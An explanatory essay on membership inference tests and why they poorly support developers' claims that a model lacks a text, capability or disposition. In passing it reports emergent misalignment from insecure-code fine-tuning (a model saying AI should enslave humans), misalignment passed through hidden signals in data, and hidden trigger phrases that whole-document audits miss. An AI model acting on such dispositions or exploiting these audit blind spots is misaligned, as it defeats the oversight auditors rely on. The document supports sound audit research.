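# Membership inference as a way to audit claims about what an AI model lacks

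## What membership tests detect and what absence claims say

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a trained machine-learning model's behavior whether particular data was in its training set. Privacy researchers built most of the tests. If an outsider can tell that a hospital used someone's record to train a model that sets drug doses for a disease, the outsider has probably learned that the person has the disease.

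Auditors of AI systems have a different reason to be interested in membership tests. They want to check absence claims, which are developers' statements that a model lacks something. For example, a developer may say that a model can no longer recite a certain book, cannot break into computer systems, or has no habit of flattering people. Membership tests appeal to auditors because they need only the model, and outsiders seldom get to see the training data. But the tests detect traces of data, and most absence claims are about something else.

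### Training, loss and memorization

A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss on a passage measures how badly it predicted the passage, and is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, a token given a one-in-two chance has a loss of one bit, and one given a one-in-1,024 chance has a loss of ten bits. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on the training data.

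A model tends to have a slightly lower loss on text from its training set than on similar text from elsewhere. Most membership tests rely on that gap.

A model can also have a low loss on a text it has not memorized. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text with the question "What is 2 to the power of 100?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that answers correctly may have stored the answer, or it may be able to multiply. They divide what a model holds about its data into generalization, which is information about the process that produces such data, and unintended memorization, which is information about the particular dataset. To measure how much of a passage a model has memorized, they first count the bits needed to encode the passage using a larger model trained on far more text, which stands in for general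 knowledge. They then count again using whichever of the two models predicts the passage better, and treat the reduction in bits as the amount memorized. If encoding a sentence takes 60 bits with the larger model and 45 with the tested model, the tested model has memorized 15 bits of it. If encoding it takes 70 bits with the tested model, that model has memorized none of it.

GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter by this measure. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. If the estimate holds at that size, the model has room for roughly one five-hundredth of a bit per token, so it can retain almost nothing specific about most of that text. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern language models are trained on too much data for membership tests to be reliable on the average piece of text. However,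 models do reproduce some training passages word for word, so they retain far more of those passages than the average suggests.

### Members, non-members and error rates

A piece of data is a member if it is in the training set and a non-member otherwise. A test computes a membership score for the data, such as the loss with its sign reversed, and flags the data as a member if the score passes a threshold. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as telling whether a record was drawn at random from the training data (the IN case) or freshly drawn from the same population (the OUT case). The population must be the same because if the non-members are all newer than the members, a test can score well by recognizing dates.

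Suppose an auditor tries a test on 2,000 documents whose status is already known. The counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR), or power, is the share of members that the test flags. If it flags 300 of 1,000 members, the TPR is 30%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. If it flags 50 of 1,000 non-members, the FPR is 5%. Loosening the test's threshold raises both rates.

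AUC ("area under the curve") sums up a test's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three members score 9, 6 and 4, and three non-members score 7, 5 and 2, the member scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.67. That is a realistic figure. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that LiRA, one of the strongest known tests, never reached 0.7 against models of up to a billion parameters under ordinary training conditions.

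The main concern in checking an absence claim is the cell with 700 documents, which the developer used but the test missed.

### From pooled DNA to neural networks

The idea came from genetics. Researchers used to assume that pooled figures, such as the share of a study group carrying each variant of a gene, hid the individuals in the pool. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that they do not. At each of hundreds of thousands of sites where human DNA commonly varies, they compared a person's genotype Y with the variant's frequency M in the pool and its frequency Pop in a reference population, and computed

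D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|.

Someone whose DNA is in the pool pulls M slightly towards their own genotype, which makes D slightly positive on average. A single site provides almost no evidence, so the method takes the mean of D over all the sites and divides it by its standard error. It could pick out people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA, and it raised no false alarms in the pools of more than forty people.

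Two weaknesses of the modern tests had already appeared. The reference population had to match the pool in ancestry, or D would measure ancestry. In mixtures of two people, the test also identified close relatives of a contributor as contributors.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, extended the question to neural networks and called it essentially the same problem. They trained "shadow models", imitations of the target whose training sets they knew, and used the outputs to train a classifier to tell members from non-members. On models built from 10,000 shopping records by commercial services, the classifier's median accuracy was 94% for Google's and 74% for Amazon's. According to Gaucher and colleagues, the next steps were a 2018 test by Yeom and colleagues that needed much less computation and used only the model's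 loss, and a 2020 proposal by Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea to use such attacks as audits that measure how much a supposedly private training method leaks. A related use is auditing deletion. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, list checking whether a model has successfully unlearned harmful text among the uses of membership tests.

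### Three kinds of absence claim

Some absence claims concern a memorized text or behaviour. For example, a publisher might demand that a developer remove a novel from a model, and the developer might reply that the model can no longer recite the first chapter. These claims are the closest to what membership tests measure, because the thing supposedly absent is itself a piece of data.

Other claims concern a capability, meaning what a model can do when someone prompts it, gives it tools or trains it further for the task. An example is "This model cannot find and exploit flaws in software." *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing its new model's weights, the parameters that anyone can then download and run. Moonshot claimed only to have reduced the model's hacking capability.

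A third kind of claim is about a disposition, or what a model tends to do in given circumstances, such as "This model does not flatter its users." Practically any chatbot can write flattery on request, so the claim can be true of a model that is able to flatter. A disposition may also show only rarely, as when a model behaves badly only after a secret trigger phrase.

### The chain of inference

An auditor who wants to back an absence claim with a membership test needs a chain of three statements, each standing in for the one above it:

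1. The model lacks X.
2. The developer did not train the model on data that teaches X.
3. The test finds no members among such data.

The auditor observes only the bottom line.

Weak power or a badly set threshold can invalidate the step from the test result to the training data. If the auditor runs the test from the table on twenty documents that the developer never used, and errors on different documents are independent, there is still a 64% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). So "finds no members" has to mean something like "flags no more than chance would produce". A few real members are easy to miss by that standard, because three members among the twenty raise the expected number of flags from 1 to only 1.75.

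The auditor's list of records can also be incomplete. A membership test checks only the records an auditor chooses to test, so it won't find any that nobody thought of. The list for a novel is short, but I doubt anyone could list everything that might teach a model to hack.

Membership claims also depend on what counts as a member. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes "not trained on x" precise with a thought experiment in which the developer has collected x, flips a coin, and on one outcome deletes x and trains on everything else. The remaining data may still include a near-copy of x. Another common definition counts a text as a member if it shares at least one n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) with the training data, so whether a text is a member depends on the choice of n.

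The inference from what the training data lacks to what the model lacks is weaker, even for memorized text. Liu and colleagues trained a model, collected 50-token passages whose second half it could complete word for word from the first, deleted those passages from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, and others, such as counting, were predictable anyway. A stricter filter that also deleted partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%, which suggests that careful deletion mostly works when nobody is trying to cheat. Liu and colleagues also showed that cheating is possible, by building fine-tuning datasets (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model) that taught a model to complete a chosen text while sharing no n-gram with it.

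A model can keep a capability even after data about it is removed, as Moonshot's model shows. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the company removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the practice environments used for reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81%, higher than its predecessor but lower than the 90.5% scored by a version without the safeguards. Much of the skill presumably comes with being good at programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Even a perfect membership test, which could have confirmed that the hacking data was gone, would not have detected the remaining skill.

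Fine-tuning can also give a model a disposition that none of the fine-tuning examples express. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes but didn't mention them. The resulting model gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. It said, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. An auditor searching the fine-tuning data for texts about enslaving humans would have found none.

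Training data can pass on bad behaviour without resembling it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the numbers alone. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from 12%. When the numbers came from a misaligned model, the model trained on them gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time.

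The scope of this effect is disputed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in open-weight models the effect depends on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters, and mostly faded when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results on OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning procedure is not public, so the two sets of findings are hard to compare. For now, I would treat the number-sequence result as a curiosity that is easily disrupted. The insecure-code result doesn't depend on a hidden signal and is enough on its own to break the chain of inference.

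### Refuting a claim and supporting one

When a developer denies having used certain data, an auditor can run a membership test on it. If the test flags the data, the auditor can offer the result as a refutation, and if it flags nothing, someone may offer that as support for the developer's claim.

A refutation depends on the test's false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can establish that rate for arbitrary data on a large commercial model, because it depends on how the same model would have behaved without the data, and outsiders cannot retrain it to find out. They make exceptions for cases such as randomly generated markers planted in advance. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a court case in which an auditor accuses a company of training on sensitive records, and the company answers by showing that the test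 also flags close neighbours of the records it used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) usefully distinguishes tests that a model's owner runs privately before release from accusations that the owner will want to contest.

Even a sound refutation may show less than the auditor wanted. It shows that the developer trained on certain data, which contradicts "we never used it". It does not show that the model has the capability or disposition that the data might have taught, or that the model can reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well their membership test did and whether they could get a model to output its training data.

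It takes much more for a negative result to support the claim that a model lacks X. The test must have had good power on the specific data in question, the auditor's list must have covered whatever teaches X, and X must be something a model cannot learn from anything else. All three conditions might hold for a single novel, but the last seems very unlikely to hold for hacking or flattery.

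## How the tests reach a verdict

A low loss on a passage is weak evidence of membership by itself, because the passage may be easy to predict. The main tests differ in what they compare the loss with.

The tests also need different kinds of access. Anyone with a chat window can read the text a model writes, but many tests need the probabilities it assigns to tokens, which commercial services often withhold. A few need the model's weights, or enough knowledge of the training code, settings and data sources to train similar models. Papers tend to call access to token probabilities "black-box", so the term can cover more than an ordinary user gets.

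### The loss threshold

The simplest test, from Yeom and colleagues, flags a passage x if the model's loss on it is below some threshold τ:

flag x if loss(x) < τ.

The auditor needs the probability that the model gave to each token of the passage. Running the passage through the model once provides these probabilities and takes almost no compute.

A single threshold does not adjust for how hard a passage is to predict. It tends to flag "one, two, three, four, five" as training data even if the passage was not in the training data, and it may miss a list of random phone numbers that was.

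In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed that a loss threshold can be poor at identifying members. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The threshold sorted members from non-members with 60% accuracy. But of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the evidence for membership should be strongest, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members.

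That last figure, though encouraging for anyone trying to confirm an absence, probably doesn't carry over to large language models. The classifier had learned to label almost all its training pictures correctly, so a high loss meant that a picture was new. But a language model often sees a text only once in training and can still predict it poorly afterwards.

### Allowing for difficulty without a second model

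Several cheap tests try to correct for how predictable a text is in itself. One of them uses zlib, an ordinary file-compression program:

score(x) = perplexity(x) / zlib(x).

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, and zlib(x) is the size of the compressed passage in bits. A low ratio suggests membership. A repetitive passage has low perplexity but also compresses to a small size, so its ratio need not be low. Another correction, the neighbour test, changes a few words of the passage and measures how much the loss rises. As *Gap-K%* (2026) describes it, a separate language model makes the changes, and the test compares the original's loss with the average loss of the altered copies.

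The best-known of these tests is Min-K% Prob, from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. Their hypothesis was that an unseen passage usually contains a few words that take the model by surprise, while a passage from the training set contains fewer. So the test ignores the easy tokens. It picks the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability and averages their log-probabilities:

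Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the E tokens picked. Shi and colleagues tried several values of k and settled on 20.

In an invented example, two ten-token passages both have an average loss of 2 bits. In the first, eight tokens have a loss of 0.5 bits and two have a loss of 8. In the second, eight have a loss of 1.75 and two have a loss of 3. A threshold on average loss cannot separate them. Min-20% scores the first passage −8 and the second −3, so the second looks more like a member.

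*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to flag unseen passages made up of common words, since these have no big surprises either. A successor, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's log-probability for the spread of the model's predictions at that position. This requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which closed models don't provide. *Gap-K%*, a more recent variant, uses the gap between the model's top prediction and the token that came next.

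All these tests take little compute, but none of them works well on pre-trained models. Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, ran most of them on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, using members and non-members from the same sources. The average AUC of every test was between 0.51 and 0.55. They also describe averaging the lowest-probability tokens as essentially a way of detecting non-members, because surprising tokens are evidence against membership, while their absence is only weak evidence for it. An audit of absence claims needs to detect non-members, but with an AUC this close to 0.5, the test does little better than chance at telling them from members.

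### LiRA

The direct way to find out how hard a passage is for a model that never trained on it is to train such a model. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), from Carlini and colleagues, does this many times over:

1. Draw many training sets from the same kind of data that the target model trained on, and put the passage into half of them.
2. Train a reference model on each. Those that had the passage are IN models and the rest are OUT models.
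3. Measure every reference model's loss on the passage, and fit one bell curve to the IN losses and another to the OUT losses.
4. Measure the target's loss ℓ on the passage, and divide the height of the IN curve at ℓ by the height of the OUT curve:

Λ = N(ℓ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(ℓ; μ_out, σ_out²).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set of losses, and N is the density of the normal distribution.

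LiRA uses a ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test at a given false positive rate flags cases where the ratio of the two likelihoods exceeds a threshold. Strictly, the likelihoods should be those of all the trained model's parameters. Nobody can calculate those, so LiRA uses the likelihoods of the loss on the one passage.

Suppose the IN models have a mean loss of 2.10 bits per token on a passage, the OUT models have a mean of 2.20, and both standard deviations are 0.05. The target's loss is 2.11. With equal standard deviations the formula reduces to

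ln Λ = [(ℓ − μ_out)² − (ℓ − μ_in)²] / 2σ²
= (0.0081 − 0.0001) / 0.005 = 1.6,

so Λ = e^1.6, or about 5. A loss of 2.11 is five times as likely if the developer trained on the passage as if it did not. (Some recent papers, such as *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026), give the logarithm, here 1.6, as the score.) If the auditor flags this passage whenever the ratio is at least that high, the bell curves imply a true positive rate of 58% and a false positive rate of 3.6%.

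LiRA can also produce evidence against membership. If the target's loss had been 2.20, the ratio would have been about 7 to 1 in favour of non-membership. But that depends on training having clearly lowered the IN models' loss on the passage. If it had lowered the mean loss only from 2.20 to 2.19, a target loss of 2.20 would give a ratio of 0.98, which is almost no evidence either way.

This matters for the "offline" version of LiRA, which takes less compute because it trains only OUT models. It calculates how often a model not trained on the passage would have a loss as low as the target's, which is 3.6% of the time for a loss of 2.11. When the target's loss is 2.20, the offline version finds nothing unusual, and an auditor can't tell whether training on the passage would have lowered the loss enough to detect. Carlini and colleagues found that the offline version loses only a little power,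 so it is a sensible choice for finding members, but an auditor trying to support a claim of absence needs the IN models.

LiRA requires only token probabilities from the target, but the auditor must be able to imitate the target's training pipeline and pay to train the reference models. Carlini and colleagues used 64 to 256 reference models, many of them small image classifiers that took six minutes each to train. For language models, Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models per experiment, and for their largest target, each reference model had a billion parameters and was trained on about 20 billion tokens. The auditor can use one set of reference models to test many passages by putting each passage in a random half of the training sets. If the auditor later wants to test a new passage, they must train new IN models.

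The method also needs tuning. Carlini and colleagues found that a classifier's losses don't follow a bell curve, so they first converted its confidence p to log(p/(1 − p)). Hayes and colleagues found that on language models the plain loss worked better than the model's raw output values (AUC 0.68 against 0.58).

LiRA is still the usual standard of comparison. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) says it is widely regarded as the leading test at very low false positive rates, although its measured power on language models is modest. U-LiRA, a variant for auditing deletion, replaces the IN models with models that learned the data and then went through the deletion procedure. Another variant, quantile regression, reduces the need for reference models by training a predictor of the scores that non-members would get. *Order of Magnitude Speedups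 for LLM Membership Inference* (2024) uses this approach in a test that needs little compute.

### RMIA

The Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) gets by with fewer reference models by also using other passages for comparison. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, start from the ratio

α(x) = p(x | target) / average p(x | reference models),

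which is high if the target predicts the passage unusually well. They then calculate the same ratio for many passages z from the same population that the target did not train on. The membership score is the share of these passages that x beats:

score(x) = share of z for which α(x) / α(z) ≥ γ.

The constant γ is at least 1 and sets how large a margin counts as a win. If γ is 1 and a passage beats 970 of 1,000 comparison passages, its score is 0.97, and flagging everything with at least that score should give a false positive rate of about 3%. This is convenient for an auditor because each threshold implies an error rate, but that rate is accurate only if the comparison passages are similar to the passage being tested.

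RMIA can run with a single reference model, and Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that it then did far better than LiRA on images. With pre-trained language models, Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA did better with one or two reference models, RMIA with four to sixteen, and LiRA again with more. They also found that RMIA is too coarse for very low false positive rates. With 10,000 comparison passages, the score changes in steps of 1/10,000, so the auditor cannot set a finer threshold.

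### Scoring one token at a time

Tao and Shokri's test, InfoRMIA, gets rid of the steps. Instead of counting wins, it measures in logarithms how far x is ahead of the comparison passages on average:

score(x) = log α(x) − Σ p(z) log α(z).

The weights p(z) are the reference models' average probabilities for the comparison passages, scaled to add up to 1. On GPT-2 models trained on news articles, with four reference models and 1,000 comparison passages, the AUC was almost the same as RMIA's (0.878 against 0.877), but the power at a false positive rate of 0.1% rose from 1.6% to 12%.

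InfoRMIA can also score individual tokens, which is the more important change for auditing. Tao and Shokri treat the prediction at each position as a separate membership test. They take x to be the token that actually came next and z to be all the other tokens in the vocabulary, so the test needs no comparison passages. Suppose the next token in a medical record is a patient's surname. The reference models give it a probability of 0.01%, the target gives it 30%, and the target has scaled down every other token in proportion. The surname's score is then about 12 bits. A word such as "the", to which the target and reference models give the same probability, scores about zero.

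An auditor can score a whole passage by averaging its token scores. Tao and Shokri show that this average can be misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on a dataset of synthetic personal information with every private item marked, and found only a weak correlation between a sequence's score and the scores of its private tokens. Two of the ten sequences that one model had memorized most strongly contained no private tokens. In long texts, the scores of ordinary words sometimes hid high scores on private ones.

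Averaging the loss over a whole record can hide a large change in a few tokens. Suppose a fine-tuning record of 1,000 tokens includes a five-token trigger phrase, and training cuts the model's loss on each of those five tokens by 8 bits and changes nothing else. The total reduction is 40 bits, so the average loss over the record falls by 0.04 bits per token. In the LiRA example, where the standard deviation was 0.05, a typical member with a trace that small would get a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 to 1. The same training would be clearly visible in the individual scores of the five tokens.

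A hidden trigger, a memorized password, or the one sentence in a long document that gives dangerous instructions may depend on a few tokens like these. An auditor who has only a whole-document score may find no sign of membership even though the model has learned exactly the part that matters.

Tao and Shokri intend token scores for people who already know which tokens are sensitive, and an auditor looking for a hidden trigger usually doesn't. The auditor also needs a copy of the record that contains the trigger, probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and at least one reference model. Tao and Shokri had no ideal reference model for pre-trained Pythia models, so they used a small Pythia model saved after one training step, when it had seen almost none of the data. The resulting average AUCs were hardly better than guessing, like those of the other tests.

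### Pooling a whole dataset

If one passage gives too little evidence, an auditor can pool the evidence from many. *Dataset Inference* (2021) introduced this idea to help owners of image models and datasets prove theft. It showed that, for a simple linear model, membership inference on single items gets worse as the training set grows, while a pooled test does not.

If training shifts a passage's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the AUC for single passages is about 0.53. A test can instead compare the average score of n suspect passages with that of n passages the developer cannot have used. The difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. With 100 passages on each side, the expected shift is 0.7 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish reliably from chance. With 1,000, it is 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference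 that large only about 1% of the time.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, turned this into a procedure for language models. Their running example is a writer who suspects that a developer trained on a book:

1. The writer supplies published passages (the suspect set) and unpublished ones of the same kind, such as rejected drafts (the validation set).
2. The auditor splits both sets in two and computes 52 membership scores for each passage in the first halves, including the loss, the zlib ratio and Min-K%.
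3. A linear model learns which combination of scores best separates suspect from validation passages.
4. The auditor applies that combination to the second halves and runs a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages.

The result is a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the developer had not used the suspect set. Maini and colleagues counted anything below 0.1 as a detection. On Pythia models, the procedure detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile, the public text collection used to train them, and never needed more than 1,000 passages. It raised no false alarms when they compared validation passages with each other. This is partly because they combine the p-values from ten random splits as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀), which is never lower than the largest of the ten. Combining them this way makes false alarms rare but reduces the test's power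 to detect real training.

The method needs only token probabilities from the model, with no reference models to pre-train. The validation set is harder to obtain. It must be strictly private and come from the same distribution as the suspect set, and few authors have enough matching unpublished drafts. When *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) used different blog posts for the two sets, small differences in topic were enough to cause false positives. The paper proposes having a language model write the validation set.

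Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three pooled tests on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. Maini's procedure did best where it had a matching validation set. On four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia, it was right 28 times out of 32. In all four errors, one at each model size, it failed to detect training on the same collection of web pages. A developer who had trained on those pages could have cited these results as evidence that they had not.

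Synthetic validation sets did worse in the same trial, with 12 right answers out of 32, because a couple of thousand passages were too few to train a good imitator. The remaining test, CoDeC, puts another passage from the same dataset before the one being scored. This usually raises the model's confidence on unfamiliar material and can lower it on memorized material, so the dataset's score is the share of passages on which confidence falls. CoDeC flagged everything, including the parts that the models had not been trained on.

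*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) pools scores at two levels, from passages to documents and from documents to collections. But its method sets the weights using 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, and an outside auditor seldom has any known members. Pooling also changes the claim under test, because a detection means that the developer used a good part of the dataset. If the absence claim is about one dangerous document among a thousand harmless ones, pooling dilutes that document's signal, just as scoring a whole passage dilutes the signal from a trigger phrase.

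### Access and cost

| Test | Access to the target | What else the auditor needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold, zlib ratio, Min-K% | Probabilities of the passage's own tokens | Nothing | One run of the passage |
| Min-K%++ | Probabilities over the whole vocabulary | Nothing | One run of the passage |
| LiRA | Probabilities of the passage's own tokens | An imitation of the training pipeline | Tens to hundreds of training runs |
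| RMIA | Probabilities of the passage's own tokens | Reference models and comparison passages | One training run or more |
| InfoRMIA on tokens | Probabilities over the whole vocabulary | At least one reference model | One training run or more |
| LLM dataset inference | Probabilities of the passages' own tokens | Private, matching validation passages | Many runs on up to a few thousand passages |

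An auditor who can see only the model's text output has fewer choices. One is n-gram coverage, which measures how much of a passage reappears when the model completes its opening. Another is CatShift, from *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), which fine-tunes the model on some of the suspect data and measures how much its completions change. The change should be larger for data that the model once learned and has partly forgotten. CatShift needs only the model's top completion, but the developer has to allow fine-tuning.

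*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* explains that tests using the model's weights do barely better than tests using its outputs, because the final loss is the strongest single predictor of membership. *Excess Separability* (2026) compares the model's internal activations on two sets of texts, but it also pools its evidence because single items give so little. For most of the tests here, having the weights helps in practice because the auditor can compute any token probability without asking for it.

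Testing a closed model requires asking for its token probabilities. Maini and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party, such as a law-enforcement agency, could obtain them and run the test. The probabilities would be enough for dataset inference, but LiRA with IN models also needs the developer's training recipe and the resources to repeat the training.

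## What statistical theory allows an auditor to conclude

LiRA's reference models supply a null distribution, which describes how the score for a passage would vary if the developer had not trained on it. An auditor needs this distribution to judge how surprising the observed score is. Much of the theory concerns what an auditor can conclude without the distribution.

### The missing null distribution

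Let T(f, x) be the score that a test gives passage x on model f, and suppose the test flags x if the score falls in some region S. Zhang and colleagues define the false positive rate for x as

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f = Train(D₀)

and D₀ is the developer's training data without x. The passage stays fixed in this definition. The chance comes from training, which starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. To measure the rate directly, an auditor would train many models on D₀ and count how many lead to a flag. But an outsider has neither D₀ nor the training recipe, and retraining a large model even once is prohibitively expensive.

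An auditor needs the true positive rate to support an absence claim. This rate is defined the same way, but with x put back into the data, and measuring it takes the same retraining.

The usual substitute is to keep the model fixed and vary the passage. The auditor collects passages that the developer cannot have used, runs the test on each, and uses the share flagged as an estimate of the false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues use a "bad model" example to show how wrong this estimate can be. Suppose that models trained without a passage x have a loss of 0 on x half of the time and a loss of 1 the other half, depending on randomness in training. Their loss on every other unseen passage is 1. The test flags any loss below 0.5. An auditor who tries it on 10,000 other unseen passages gets no flags and estimates a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate for x is 50%. Collecting more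 passages doesn't help, because the loss on x varies between training runs and the auditor has only one run.

The reverse is also possible. If training lowers the loss to 0 on every member except x, a trial on known members suggests a power of 100%, even though the power on x is zero. A test that reliably detects other documents may therefore still miss the one in dispute.

Some researchers take suspect passages from just before a model's cutoff date and non-members from just after it, which avoids most of the distribution shift that spoils many benchmarks. But the cutoff is only the date of the newest data. If a developer whose cutoff is April 2023 last copied a newspaper's site in 2022, none of the newspaper's articles from March 2023 are members. A test on those articles would correctly find no members, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the developer had never used the newspaper.

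Maini and colleagues' comparison with unpublished drafts has a different problem. Publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have published "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone", and that a developer removes every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version than to the Leo Osborne version, because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. To get the null distribution right, someone would have to replace the name everywhere on the web and retrain the model.

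### Ranking a random marker

A data owner can avoid all this by drawing a marker x at random from a set X of candidates, such as all nine-digit numbers, and putting it in an article before publishing it. Later, an auditor computes the model's loss on every candidate, or on a random sample if there are too many. The test flags x if it is among the k candidates with the lowest loss.

**Lemma.** If the owner draws x uniformly from X, and the model f is independent of x when the developer has not trained on x, then the false positive rate is at most k/|X|.

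**Proof.** Any fixed model f puts the candidates in some order, with at most k of them in the first k places. Since x is uniform and independent of f, the chance that x is among them is at most k/|X|. This bound is the same for every f, so it also holds on average over all the models that training might have produced.

With 1,000 candidates and k = 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the training data or retrain anything. A "bad" model that behaves oddly on one candidate is no longer a problem, because the owner has only a one-in-1,000 chance of drawing that candidate.

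The independence condition can fail if people quote or discuss the marker, because the model can then learn it from them even though the developer left out the original article. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest hiding a meaningless string in a page's code, where only web crawlers are likely to read it.

The same reasoning applies to extraction, where an auditor tries a set P of prompts and one of them makes the model output the disputed text exactly. If U is the set of plausible outputs, and all of them are about equally likely beforehand, the false positive rate is at most roughly |P|/|U|. For a 50-token passage with only two plausible choices at each token, U has about 10¹⁵ members, so even a thousand prompts give a false positive rate of around one in a trillion. The estimate fails for predictable texts, such as a sequence of consecutive numbers.

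The lemma limits only false alarms. A marker that ranks 500th out of 1,000 is a typical result for a developer who never used the article. The same result would also be expected if the developer used the article but the model did not retain the marker, or if the developer's software stripped out hidden code and kept the text. Researchers use controlled training runs to measure how often models retain such markers.

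### The bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure. Informally, it means that adding or removing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any result. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data and any set S of possible results,

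Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε limits how much any probability can grow, and δ is a small allowance for rare failures.

This gives a limit on every membership test. Let D contain a record and let D′ be the same data without it. Let S be the set of models on which the test flags the record. Then the probability on the left is the test's true positive rate, the probability on the right is its false positive rate, and

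TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, a test with a false positive rate of 1% has a power of at most 1.1%. If ε is 4, the limit is 55%, which is a weak guarantee.

An auditor can also use the inequality in the other direction. Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR].

Suppose an auditor trains a model 1,000 times with a record and 1,000 times without it, and a test flags the record on 300 of the first group and 50 of the second. The estimated power is 30% and the estimated false positive rate is 5%, so with δ = 0 the formula gives ln 6, or about 1.8. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) sets out a procedure that accounts for error in these estimates by using the unfavourable ends of their confidence intervals. Here the power could be as low as 27% and the false positive rate as high as 6.5%, which gives a lower bound on ε of about 1.4. That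 is evidence against a developer's claim that ε is 1.

An audit of this kind produces only a lower bound. If the test had flagged the record 50 times in both groups, the bound would have been zero, which is a valid lower bound for every training procedure, however much it leaks. An audit can therefore refute a claim that a record had no influence, but it cannot prove such a claim, because a better test might find influence that this one missed. The best possible test would settle the question, but nobody can calculate the likelihoods it needs.

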